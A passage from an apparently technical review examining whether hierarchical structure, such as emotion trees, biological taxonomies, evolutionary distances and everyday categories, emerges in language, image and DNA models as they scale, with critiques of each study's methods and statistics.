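To test whether fast memorization causes the decline, an experiment would need to vary model size, the number of entities in each category, and how often each fact appears. It would use either the same learning rate for every model or the best rate for each size, and would record both the induction advantage and how well clustering recovers the tree. If fast memorization is the cause, induction should improve most in the larger models as the number of entities per category grows, and these models should eventually overtake the smaller ones. If the larger models still lag with hundreds of entities in each category, the explanation is probably wrong.

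Making the facts rarer would test whether forgetting holds back the smaller models, but this may be hard with short training runs. In Sobotka and colleagues' preliminary attempts with sparser facts, the models failed to learn even the facts they were taught, so they had nothing to generalize from.

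## Emotion trees in Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2025) inferred trees of emotion words from the predictions of three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The trees became larger and deeper with model size, whereas larger models did worse with Sobotka and colleagues' invented taxonomy. The largest Llama model is almost six times the size of any in the experiments above. However, the size of a tree depends on how a model spreads its probability over words as well as on what it has learned about emotions.

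Emotions are a convenient test because psychologists have already built a human emotion tree to compare with the models' trees. The one Zhao and colleagues use comes from 1987 work by Phillip Shaver and three colleagues. According to Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison's *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (1999), its top level separates positive from negative emotions, the next contains anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise, and below these are 25 groups of near-synonyms. Researchers build such trees by clustering people's judgements of how similar the words are, according to *Your words went straight to my heart*.

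The human emotion tree is less settled than the biological classification of animals. *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, a study of Finnish words, used a clustering method that lets a word belong to several groups, because emotion categories overlap.

### From word probabilities to a tree

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing as many different emotions as possible. After each sentence they added "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded how probable the model found each of Shaver's 135 emotion words as the next word. This gives a table $Y$ with one row per sentence and one column per emotion. They then compute what they call the matching matrix:

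$$C = Y^\top Y, \qquad C_{ij} = \sum_n Y_{ni}Y_{nj}$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is large if the sentences that make emotion $i$ probable also make emotion $j$ probable. Emotion $a$ becomes a child of emotion $b$ if

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ib}} < \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}}$$

where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The first ratio estimates how likely $b$ is given $a$, and the condition requires this to be high. The second condition requires $a$ to be less likely given $b$ than $b$ is given $a$.

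Here is an invented example with three sentences and only two emotion words:

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The entry for joy with itself is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.81$. For optimism with itself it is 0.10, and for the two together it is $0.08 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.26$. The ratios are therefore

$$\frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.10} = 0.72 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.26}{0.26 + 1.81} = 0.13$$

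Optimism becomes a child of joy at any threshold below 0.72, but joy can't become a child of optimism at any threshold because the second condition fails in that direction.

Both ratios in the second condition have the same numerator, so the condition only requires the total for $b$ (here 2.07) to exceed the total for $a$ (0.36). When the emotion words together receive the same probability in every sentence, as they do here, each word's total is proportional to the probability it receives overall, so the parent is the word that the model predicts more. This rules out loops, but it also makes the direction of a link depend on the choice of sentences. If GPT-4o had written many more sentences about irritation than about anger, irritation could have become the parent of anger.

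*Learning Concept Hierarchies through Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Anoop, Asharaf and Deepak, 2016) used a similar test to extract hierarchies from collections of documents. It places "dial-up internet" under "network connection" if every document that mentions the first also mentions the second, and some documents mention only the second. Park and colleagues' definition by sets of words uses the same idea.

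Next-word probabilities can't meet such a strict standard because they must sum to one. Any probability a model gives to "optimism" is unavailable to "joy", even if the person in the sentence feels both. Suppose a better model gave "optimism" 0.9 and "joy" 0.05 in every optimistic sentence, and gave "optimism" nothing elsewhere. The first ratio would fall to about 0.05, and the link would disappear at most thresholds. The method finds a hierarchy only where a model divides its probability between a specific word and a more general one, so it would find no tree in a model that always chose the most specific word with confidence.

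### Larger trees in larger models

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave no meaningful tree. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama trees grew at each step from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, both in average depth and in total path length, which is the sum of the depths of all the words in a tree. An appendix shows the same trend at several other thresholds.

Total path length is a poor measure of how well a model organizes emotions, because it also grows with the number of words in the tree. If optimism, pride and relief sit directly below joy, each at depth 1, the total is 3. Adding contentment and amusement beside them raises it to 5, although the tree is no deeper. Zhao and colleagues interpret the number of words as the breadth of a model's emotional vocabulary. Average depth is more informative because it stays at 1 for the words below joy in this example. It also rose with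 model size, which is better evidence that larger models' trees have more levels.

Even so, the trees could be deeper in larger models for reasons other than a better understanding of emotions. Models of different sizes may differ in how strongly they concentrate probability on one word, and this alone can create or remove links. Varying the threshold doesn't correct for this difference. A fairer comparison would limit every model to the same words, adjust the probabilities so that all the models were equally confident on average, and report how large a tree the method finds after shuffling each word's probabilities among the sentences.

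The comparison also includes only three sizes from one family, in which width grows with parameter count. GPT-2 adds little evidence about scale because it is a much older model from a different developer, and its training data may explain its failure just as well as its size does.

The sentences GPT-4o wrote are another limitation. All the models received the same ones, so they can't explain the trend on their own, but they may suit some models better than others. The instructions also allowed sentences to contain emotion words, so a model could sometimes repeat a word instead of inferring the emotion. Zhao and colleagues point out that if GPT-4o understands an emotion such as surprise poorly, it may write too few sentences about it.

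### Agreement with the human wheel

Shaver's tree is often drawn as a wheel, with the broad emotions at the centre and the specific ones around the edge. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* has a lay summary on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, which states that the trees of larger models "increasingly resemble" those from human psychology. The numbers in the paper's appendix don't support a steady increase. Zhao and colleagues compared each tree with the wheel in two ways. They checked whether pairs of words in the same cluster of the tree were also close on the wheel, and whether the number of links between two words matched their distance on the wheel. The correlations were:

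| Model | Clusters | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest agreement on both measures, although the 405-billion-parameter model had the largest tree. All six correlations differ significantly from zero, but these tests don't compare the models with one another. Significance is also easy to reach here because the 9,045 word pairs come from only 135 words and are far from independent.

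The largest model's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it organizes emotions badly. The human tree has only a few levels, so a model that draws finer distinctions will add links that have no counterpart on the wheel. For the same reason, a larger tree isn't evidence that a model organizes emotions more as humans do. The research note on the group's website, Physics of AI, is more cautious than the lay summary and describes the results as suggesting "partial alignment" with human taxonomies.

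Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, distinguishes the broad branches of the emotion tree well, but the evidence that it distinguishes the fine ones is weaker. For each of the 135 emotion words, GPT-4o wrote 20 scenes that implied the emotion without naming it. Llama picked the exact word for 15.2% of the scenes and a word from the correct one of six broad groups for 87.1%. Always guessing sadness, the largest group, would have given the correct group for 27%. The exact-word test is harsh, since many of the words are near-synonyms and people would often disagree about them too.

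Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to smells. They took 126 words from the Davis Wine Aroma Wheel, a chart for describing wines, and had GPT-4o write 10 sentences for each. The tree from Llama 3.1 405B grouped most aromas as the wheel does. This suggests that the method works outside emotions, but they tried only one model, so the test can't show an effect of size. The aroma wheel and the emotion wheel both date from the 1980s and have probably appeared many times in the models' training text, so part of the match could come from descriptions of the wheels. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their taxonomy.

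### Different trees from the same model

Experiments on social bias provide the strongest evidence that these trees don't measure a fixed internal hierarchy. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 405B to name emotions from the point of view of different people, using phrases such as "As a 10-year-old". Most of the trees had about 100 links. The trees for a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old differed in 69 links, and those for people with high and low incomes differed in 36. A few words in the prompt can therefore change the tree considerably without any change in the model's weights.

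Across 26 such personas, total path length had a correlation of 0.84 with how accurately the model recognized emotions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shape of the tree predicts this ability. But much of the correlation may arise because the model overuses some answers, which lowers accuracy and leaves fewer words for the tree. When it answered as a physically disabled person, for example, it labelled 26.5% of all scenes as frustration. Average depth, which depends less on the number of words, had a correlation of only 0.48.

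Some of the model's errors resemble people's. In a study with 60 participants, Black participants were more likely to interpret frightening scenes as showing anger, and the model made the same error when it answered as a Black person. Women recognized emotions more accurately than men, but the model did worse when it answered as a woman. Participants had to choose among the six broad emotions, so the study couldn't test whether the finer branches of the model's tree are human-like. Researchers could test this by asking people to complete the same 5,000 sentences and building a tree from their answers by the same method.

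### Emotions in the models' internal vectors

A tree built from a model's outputs may not match how its internal vectors are arranged. Zhao and colleagues clustered the internal representations of the 135 emotions in GPT-2 and the three Llama models. These hierarchies also became deeper with model size, but their groups did not match those of human psychology. Zhao and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer their own method. The mismatch could equally mean that the models produce human-like answers from an internal arrangement that is not very human-like, or that simple clustering missed the relevant structure.

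*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma 2 models, makes the last explanation plausible. It used 205,200 short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged a model's internal vectors over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all stories. He then removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect generic properties of text such as word frequency.

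Before this cleaning, the main direction of variation in the smaller models' input embeddings (the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. After cleaning, the correlation was about 0.5. Patterns unrelated to emotion might therefore also have obscured human-like groups in the Llama clusters.

Hollowell found nearly the same arrangement of emotions in the cleaned vectors at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. He listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of emotions in each model, and the lists from any two models scored above 0.99 on a measure where identical lists score 1. When he sorted the emotions into ten groups, the groups from two different models agreed about as well as those from repeated runs on a single model.

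The first principal component, which roughly separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, accounted for less of the variation in larger models, falling from 32% in the 2-billion-parameter base model to 30% in the 9-billion one and 27% in the 27-billion one. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness stayed at about 0.7. The larger models thus kept the broadest division of Shaver's tree but had relatively more variation in other directions. This is roughly what the co-occurrence theory predicts if those directions carry finer distinctions, though Hollowell did not determine what they represent. A simple classifier could tell the 171 emotions apart about equally well at every size, so this shift did not make the emotions noticeably more distinct.

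If the Llama models behave similarly, their trees could grow mainly because larger models use more emotion words in their answers, with little change in how they arrange emotions internally. But Hollowell's largest model is much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and sorting emotions into ten flat groups can't show whether a hierarchy has gained levels. Google also trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by distillation from a larger model, which may have made them more alike. The stories could have had the same effect, since Hollowell found that simple word counts, without a language model, were enough to match emotions between two sets of stories on different topics.

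## The tree of life in biological image models trained on 1 to 214 million images

The Llama and Gemma comparisons vary the number of parameters, and with it the width of the models' vectors. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data more cleanly in *BIOCLIP 2*. They trained the same architecture to identify organisms in photographs, using 1, 10, 50 and 214 million images. With more images, the model separated freshwater fish more clearly from other fish, although no label mentioned habitat. The differences between young and adult animals of one species also became more nearly perpendicular to the differences between species.

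### Training on full taxonomic names

BioCLIP 2 has an image encoder that turns a photograph into a vector of 768 entries and a text encoder that does the same for a label. The labels include common names, scientific names and full classifications. For a house sparrow, the full classification is Animalia, Chordata, Aves, Passeriformes, Passeridae, Passer, domesticus. Its 214 million training images cover about 952,000 taxa (named groups, mostly species).

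The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls each image towards its own label and away from others. If $z$ is the vector of an image and $c_s$ that of the correct label, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot c_s/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot c_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over the candidate labels and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss responds to small differences. The labels for house sparrow and tree sparrow share six of their seven names, so the text encoder tends to give them similar vectors, and the images follow.

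The taxonomy therefore comes from the labels, so BioCLIP 2 can't show that a model would discover it from pictures alone. It can still show how more data affects distinctions that the labels leave out, such as habitat, age and sex.

All four models started from a version of CLIP, a general image-and-text model, already trained on about two billion captioned web images. The run on all 214 million images made 30 passes through the data. If the smaller runs made as many, the 1-million-image model processed 30 million organism images and the largest model 6.4 billion, so part of any trend could come from longer training. The smallest dataset also has only about one image per taxon, which gives a model little chance to learn how much a species varies.

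### Habitats and beaks

Much of the evidence on how species are arranged comes from plots. Gu and colleagues used t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close together. Before any biological training, freshwater fish overlapped heavily with the rest, and each larger training set separated them further. Among Darwin's finches, the original CLIP mixed up the small-beaked warbler finches and the tree finches, while BioCLIP 2 separated them and arranged the finches roughly by beak size.

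These plots are weak evidence that the model learned about beaks or habitats as such. t-SNE doesn't preserve large distances well, so the order of groups across a plot can be misleading. Beak size also follows the finches' family tree, which the labels partly describe. Likewise, nearly all carp live in fresh water and all tuna live in the sea, so a model that groups fish by family will also separate many of them by habitat. Comparing freshwater and marine species within the same family would be a better test of whether the model learned about habitat.

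Gu and colleagues also kept the models frozen and trained simple classifiers on their vectors. The scores below are percentages. The middle column comes from a separate run with the same image encoder on an older collection of 10 million images:

| Task | CLIP only | 10 million | 214 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat and ecological role of fish (FishNet) | 27.9 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Attributes of unfamiliar animals (AwA2) | 61.6 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
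| Sorting plants that include new species (Herbarium 19) | 18.2 | 30.4 | 48.6 |
| 164 two-way distinctions in nature photographs (NeWT) | 83.4 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| Plant diseases (PlantDoc) | 22.3 | 38.7 | 40.4 |

More data improved the scores on every task, but the AwA2 score fell before it rose. In the main comparison, the model trained on 1 million images also did worse on AwA2 than CLIP with no biological training. A small amount of specialized training may damage general knowledge, which much more of the same training later restores. However, AwA2 scores are less reliable because the test covers only five kinds of animal.

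### Juveniles and adults, males and females

Models trained on more images were better at distinguishing variants of a species, such as male and female mallards, even though the variants have the same label. They were also better at recognizing species across variants. Gu and colleagues tested the first ability by training a classifier to tell the variants apart, and the second by training a classifier to recognize species from one variant, such as juveniles, and testing it on the other. Ignoring age and sex would help with the second task but make the first impossible.

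Both can improve if the two kinds of information occupy different directions. To measure this, the researchers used the explained-variance ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\|U^\top D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_F^2}$$

The columns of $D$ are differences between variants of a species, such as juvenile and adult. $U$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the species prototypes, where each prototype is a vector representing a whole species. $\rho$ is therefore the share of the within-species difference that lies in directions used to separate species.

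Suppose that species differ only in the first two of three entries, and that a juvenile differs from an adult by (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). The squared length of this difference is 1.69, and the first two entries contribute 0.25, so $\rho$ is 0.15. If $\rho$ were 0, growing up would not change the entries that distinguish species, so it would never make an animal look like another species.

In Gu and colleagues' plots, $\rho$ falls for both age and sex as the training data grows. Vector width can't explain the fall, because although wider vectors are closer to perpendicular by chance, as the WordNet tests showed, the width here is 768 in every model. The expected $\rho$ for a random difference is the number of independent species directions divided by the width, so it stays at about 0.004 for 3 species and 0.065 for 50.

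Chance could still affect $\rho$ in a subtler way. Nearly all of a model's 768-entry vectors can lie along a few dozen directions, where random differences overlap more. If biological training spread the vectors across more directions, $\rho$ could fall even if training did not specifically separate age from species. Comparing $\rho$ with its value for random vectors with the same covariance as the model's would show whether this happened.

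The second measure, the Fisher discriminant ratio, compares the distance between two variants with the spread inside each:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors of, say, juveniles and adults, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ their standard deviations. The ratio rose with more data. However, the numerator and the denominator both shrank, and the denominator shrank more. The average juvenile and the average adult actually moved closer together, but the images around each average tightened even faster. Training thus reduced the difference in absolute terms while making it easier to detect.

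### Why the training leaves room for variation

Gu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 concerns what the loss does to an image vector $z = \mu_s + \delta$, where $\mu_s$ is the prototype of its species (here the vector of the species' label) and $\delta$ is a small deviation, for example because the animal is young. Let $w_k$ be the probability that the model would assign an image located exactly at $\mu_s$ to species $k$. If the model already separates species well, the part of the loss that is proportional to $\delta$ almost vanishes. The next part is

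$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\left[\sum_k w_k(\delta\cdot\mu_k)^2-\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\delta\cdot\mu_k\Big)^2\right]$$

The bracket is the variance of $\delta\cdot\mu_k$ across species, weighted by $w_k$. It is large if the deviation makes the image match some plausible species much better than others, and zero if the deviation is perpendicular to all the prototypes. A perpendicular deviation of any size therefore does not make the species harder to identify.

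This condition cannot be met exactly, because no direction in 768 dimensions is perpendicular to all 952,000 prototypes. The weights relax it, because a species that the model would never confuse with $s$ has a $w_k$ close to zero and hardly matters. Young gulls of several species look much alike, so a "juvenile" direction that pointed from one gull towards another would raise the loss, but the same direction could overlap with the prototype of an orchid with almost no effect on the loss. If this explanation is right, more data lowers $\rho$ because it gives the model more chances to correct confusions between similar species.

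The theorem shows that variation can survive, but doesn't explain why age and sex in particular become easier to detect. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes encoding them, but the same is true of the background and the camera angle. Perhaps a model has to detect juvenile plumage to name a juvenile bird, and the information remains in the vector afterwards. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the growing separation but have not proved it.

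When an ordinary classifier is trained for a long time, all images of a class may converge on one point, with the points for different classes equally far apart. Under this "neural collapse", the taxonomy would be lost, since a house sparrow would be as far from a tree sparrow as from a whale. Gu and colleagues argue that BioCLIP 2 avoids this because related species share most of their label, which keeps their prototypes close, and because there are far more classes than dimensions, which prevents equal spacing.

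### Changing the labels and the model size

To test how much the full classification contributes, Gu and colleagues trained a model on the older 10-million-image collection with scientific names alone. The FishNet score fell by only 1.3%, and the model still separated species and the variants within them. This test removes only part of the hierarchy, because a scientific name includes the genus, so *Passer domesticus* and *Passer montanus* still share a word. The result suggests that the higher ranks add fairly little to what the model learns about habitat, and that separating variants within a species doesn't depend on them.

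A third model classified images into numbered classes, without any text, and did worse on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues point out that a classifier with so many classes is hard to optimize, so this model's poor scores can't be attributed to the missing hierarchy alone.

A separate test of model size, again on 10 million images, replaced the original BioCLIP's image encoder (a ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters) with BioCLIP 2's (a ViT-L/14, with about 300 million). The larger encoder was more accurate on all the benchmarks, but a model can become more accurate without becoming more orthogonal. Orthogonality grew with the amount of training data, and it is unknown whether it also grows with the number of parameters.

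### Evolutionary distance in a DNA model

Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained with much less taxonomic information. It learned by predicting the next nucleotide, or letter of DNA, in sequences totaling 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. In August 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that distances between species inside Evo 2 follow the evolutionary tree. Goodfire's later essay, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, describes "the entire tree of life" as lying on a curved surface in the model, but the test covered only about 2,400 species of bacteria.

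*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), by Jake Yukich and a colleague, describes Goodfire's method and an attempt to repeat it. For each species, the researchers gave the model stretches of 4,000 nucleotides covering about 5% of the genome. They averaged its vectors at layer 24 over the second half of each stretch, and then over all the stretches, to get one vector per species. They compared the distances between these vectors with the distances along the branches of a standard bacterial tree, using three methods:

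- **Direct distance.** They measured the cosine distance between each pair of vectors.
- **Distance along the surface.** They linked every species to its 27 nearest neighbours and took the shortest path through the links. If the species lie on a curved surface, this path follows the curve instead of cutting across it.
- **Distance after a projection.** They trained a linear map to 10 dimensions so that the angles between species would match their evolutionary distances.

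The correlations with evolutionary distance were:

| Distance | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Along the surface | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| After the projection | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The replication supports a link between the model's vectors and evolution, but a much weaker one than Goodfire reported. Yukich and his co-author suspect that their choice of species caused the difference, because the species came from three blocks of the training data and may cover the tree unevenly. The gap is harder to explain away because the replication fitted and tested the projection on the same species, which normally raises a score, whereas Goodfire tested it on branches of the tree that it had left out of the fitting.

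Evo 2's training data also included some labels. In a later stage of training, a tag with the organism's classification appeared every 131,000 nucleotides. For the replication, the researchers took DNA from that stage's data and left the tags out of the model's input, but the model could have learned from them during training. The tags are a tiny part of the data, and comparing Evo 2 before and after that stage would show whether they matter.

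Even a perfect correlation would not show that Evo 2 represents ancestry. Related bacteria have similar DNA, including similar preferences among the three-letter codes for the same amino acid. A model that gave similar vectors to similar DNA would therefore reproduce much of the tree without representing ancestry. Averaging over many stretches of DNA makes the result unlikely to depend on particular shared genes, but it does not remove patterns that run through a whole genome. A simple count of short DNA sequences, scored in the same way, would be a useful baseline.

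A stricter test is to build a tree from the model's distances and compare its branches with those of a reference tree. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* does this for proteins using neighbour joining, an algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly merging pairs of close relatives. The paper scores the result by how many groupings differ between the two trees.

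Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* mentions versions of Evo 2 with 7 and 40 billion parameters. The replication used only the 7-billion version and infers from the layer numbers that Goodfire did too, so neither result shows whether a larger model contains a better tree. For proteins, size matters less than what a model learns to do. Phyla, a 24-million-parameter model designed to place proteins by evolutionary distance, built more accurate trees than the general protein models ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ProGen-XLarge, with 6.4 billion.

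## Human categories and typical members in more than 40 language models

Everyday categories are looser than a biological classification like the one in BioCLIP 2's labels, which gives each species exactly one place. People agree that a robin is a bird, but they find some birds much better examples than others and disagree about borderline cases. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compared these everyday categories with the vectors of more than 40 models, most with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The models grouped English words roughly as people do, but larger models were no better at it than small ones. Few models of any size reflected which members people find typical.

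### The data from psychology

The human data come from three classic studies. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people organize a category around its best examples, or prototypes, rather than a list of features that every member shares. Her 1973 study covers 48 items in 8 categories, and her 1975 study has typicality ratings for 552 items in 10 categories. People rated an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a poor one. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg added 449 items in 18 categories, and also recorded how sure people were that each item belonged to its category.

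Together these make 1,049 items. Shani and colleagues count 34 categories, although the three lists add up to 36.

### Agreement on category boundaries

To get a vector for "robin", the researchers gave each model the sentence "This is a robin." and averaged the vectors of the word's tokens at every layer. They then grouped the vectors by k-means, which divides them into $K$ clusters to minimize the total squared distance from each vector to its cluster's average. They set $K$ to the number of human categories.

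They scored the match between clusters and categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

$U$ is the human grouping and $V$ is the model's. $I(U;V)$ is the information, in bits, that one grouping provides about the other, $H$ is the number of bits needed to specify an item's group, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average $I$ when items are assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

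For an invented example, suppose a model placed six animals along a line:

| Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Trout | Salmon | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With $K = 2$, k-means puts the penguin with the fish. The mutual information between the two groupings is 0.46 bits, of which 0.18 would be expected by chance, and the average of $H(U)$ and $H(V)$ is 0.96. Subtracting the chance value from both gives an AMI of 0.28 / 0.78, or about 0.36. One misplaced animal lowers the score by almost two-thirds because the set is so small.

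In the real data, AMI at the best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, although the largest model in the study is more than 200 times its size. In English, AMI at the best layer had no systematic relation to parameter count or computation per token. The lack of a relation is more surprising because larger models usually have more layers, and picking the best of many noisy scores should raise their scores.

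Size did matter when Shani and colleagues had the items machine-translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Larger models agreed better with the human categories in all four languages. The researchers suggest that small models were trained on too little text in these languages, while even the smallest were trained on enough English. That fits the co-occurrence theory, in which extra text helps by making the word counts less noisy. But the larger models may have been trained on more Spanish and Russian, in which case the trend is due to training data rather than parameter count.

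### Why BERT-large might have an advantage

BERT is an encoder, so each word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it. Nearly all the larger models in the study are decoders, in which a word's vector can draw only on the words before it. For "blue jay", a decoder computes the vector for "blue" without using "jay", so the average of the two vectors includes one that doesn't reflect the bird. The problem is common, since Llama's tokenizer splits the items into 2.19 tokens on average and BERT's into 1.65. The researchers compared four ways of combining tokens and chose averaging because its results varied least, but they tested only eight models, with at most 7 billion parameters each.

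Decoders are also less likely to keep a clean summary of a word in their last layers, which prepare the prediction of the next word. Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the layers of a language model into three phases: broad mixing of information between tokens, compressed computation with little mixing, and selective refinement. They use these phases to explain why tasks that compare vectors work best at middle layers while text generation benefits from all layers. Choosing the best layer for each model, as Shani and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem.

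These points weaken the comparison between BERT and the large decoders, but they don't explain why large decoders did no better than small ones, since both process text from left to right. Size may not have helped because the task is too easy. Word2vec and GloVe, a similar co-occurrence method, scored nearly as well as the best layers of modern language models. If pairwise word statistics are enough to separate birds from furniture, as Nava and Wyart's theory implies, billions of extra parameters should make little difference to the scores.

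The first version of the study used only the input embeddings. Such a test leaves out nearly all of a 70-billion-parameter model's parameters, so the model's total size is almost irrelevant. The revised version still reports these scores, but inconsistently. The text gives an AMI of about 0.45, whereas an appendix table gives 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.17 for every decoder. The same table lists negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so something in the table is probably mislabelled. The conclusions about model size are more reliable where they rest on the contextual vectors.

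### Weak agreement on typicality

If a model represented typicality as people do, the vector for "robin" would be closer to its category than the vector for "penguin". Shani and colleagues tested this with Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. The first version of the paper measured each item's cosine similarity to the category's name, such as "bird", while the captions in the revision refer to its similarity to the centre of the category. For most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. A selection of the results:

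| Model | Input, Rosch 1975 | Input, McCloskey | Best layer, Rosch 1975 | Best layer, McCloskey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |

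The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on the input embeddings but worse at the best layer (the one with the highest AMI). The Qwen models show no steady trend either. With about 500 items per dataset, chance can move a correlation by about 0.04, so many of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. The gap between word2vec and every large decoder is much too big to explain that way.

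The best layer for sorting words into categories was often a poor one for typicality. The two goals may conflict. In the invented example, the penguin is the bird farthest from the average bird, as people would expect, but that distance also leads k-means to group it with the fish. A model that placed all birds in a tight cluster would get a higher AMI but leave less room for differences between typical and atypical birds.

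The low correlations could also come from the method. Rosch's bird list includes "bat", which people rate as a poor example of a bird. A model might place the word far from birds because bats are mammals or because "bat" can also mean a baseball bat, and the sentence "This is a bat." doesn't show which sense is meant. The sign of the correlations is also unclear. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items and higher cosines mean more central ones, so human-like models should have negative correlations. The researchers presumably reversed one of the scales, since otherwise word2vec would be the least human-like model.

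Asking a model directly for typicality ratings can give different results from measuring the distances between its word vectors. In a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, as reported in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025). A model can therefore rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin even if its word vectors don't reflect the difference. The ratings could also draw on published lists, since Rosch's studies are famous.

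### The compression objective

Categories save effort by treating different things as the same, at the price of losing what distinguishes them. Shani and colleagues combine the two costs into one score, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|C_c|\log_2|C_c|}_{\text{complexity}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|C_c|\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

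Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the number in category $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance from the category's members to their centre. The complexity term depends only on the sizes of the categories. It is 0 if everything is in one category and $\log_2|X|$ if every item has its own. Distortion is highest in the first case and 0 in the second. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between complexity and distortion, and the main comparison uses $\beta = 1$.

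For the six animals, the scores are:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: three birds, three fish | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| K-means: robin and sparrow, the rest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

The models' clusters also scored lower than the human categories at most values of $K$ in the study. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep categories that are less compact but more useful for reasoning and communication.

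The example shows why this doesn't follow. K-means minimizes distortion, which is half of the score. With the same number of groups, human categories can't have less distortion than the best k-means solution, so they could score better only through uneven group sizes. The distances also come from the model's own vectors. The human grouping scored worse in the example because the model had put the penguin near the trout, yet this counts against the human grouping. A grouping based on people's own sense of similarity would probably score worse in any space that differs from theirs.

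Another problem with the objective is that it depends on the scale of the model's vectors. If they were all twice as long, distortion would be four times as large while complexity stayed the same, so $\beta = 1$ would balance the two differently. Scores from different models are therefore comparable only if their vectors are on a common scale. Among 13 instruction-tuned models, the score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam ($r = -0.20$, $p = 0.51$).

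A fairer test would measure distortion in a space based on human perception. Researchers have done this for colour, defining complexity as the information that colour words carry about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy as how well a listener can recover the colour. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reproduces the earlier result that languages from around the world lie near the best possible trade-off between the two. Similar results exist for names of household objects. People's categories are evidently not wasteful in general, though colour is a much simpler domain than furniture or sport.

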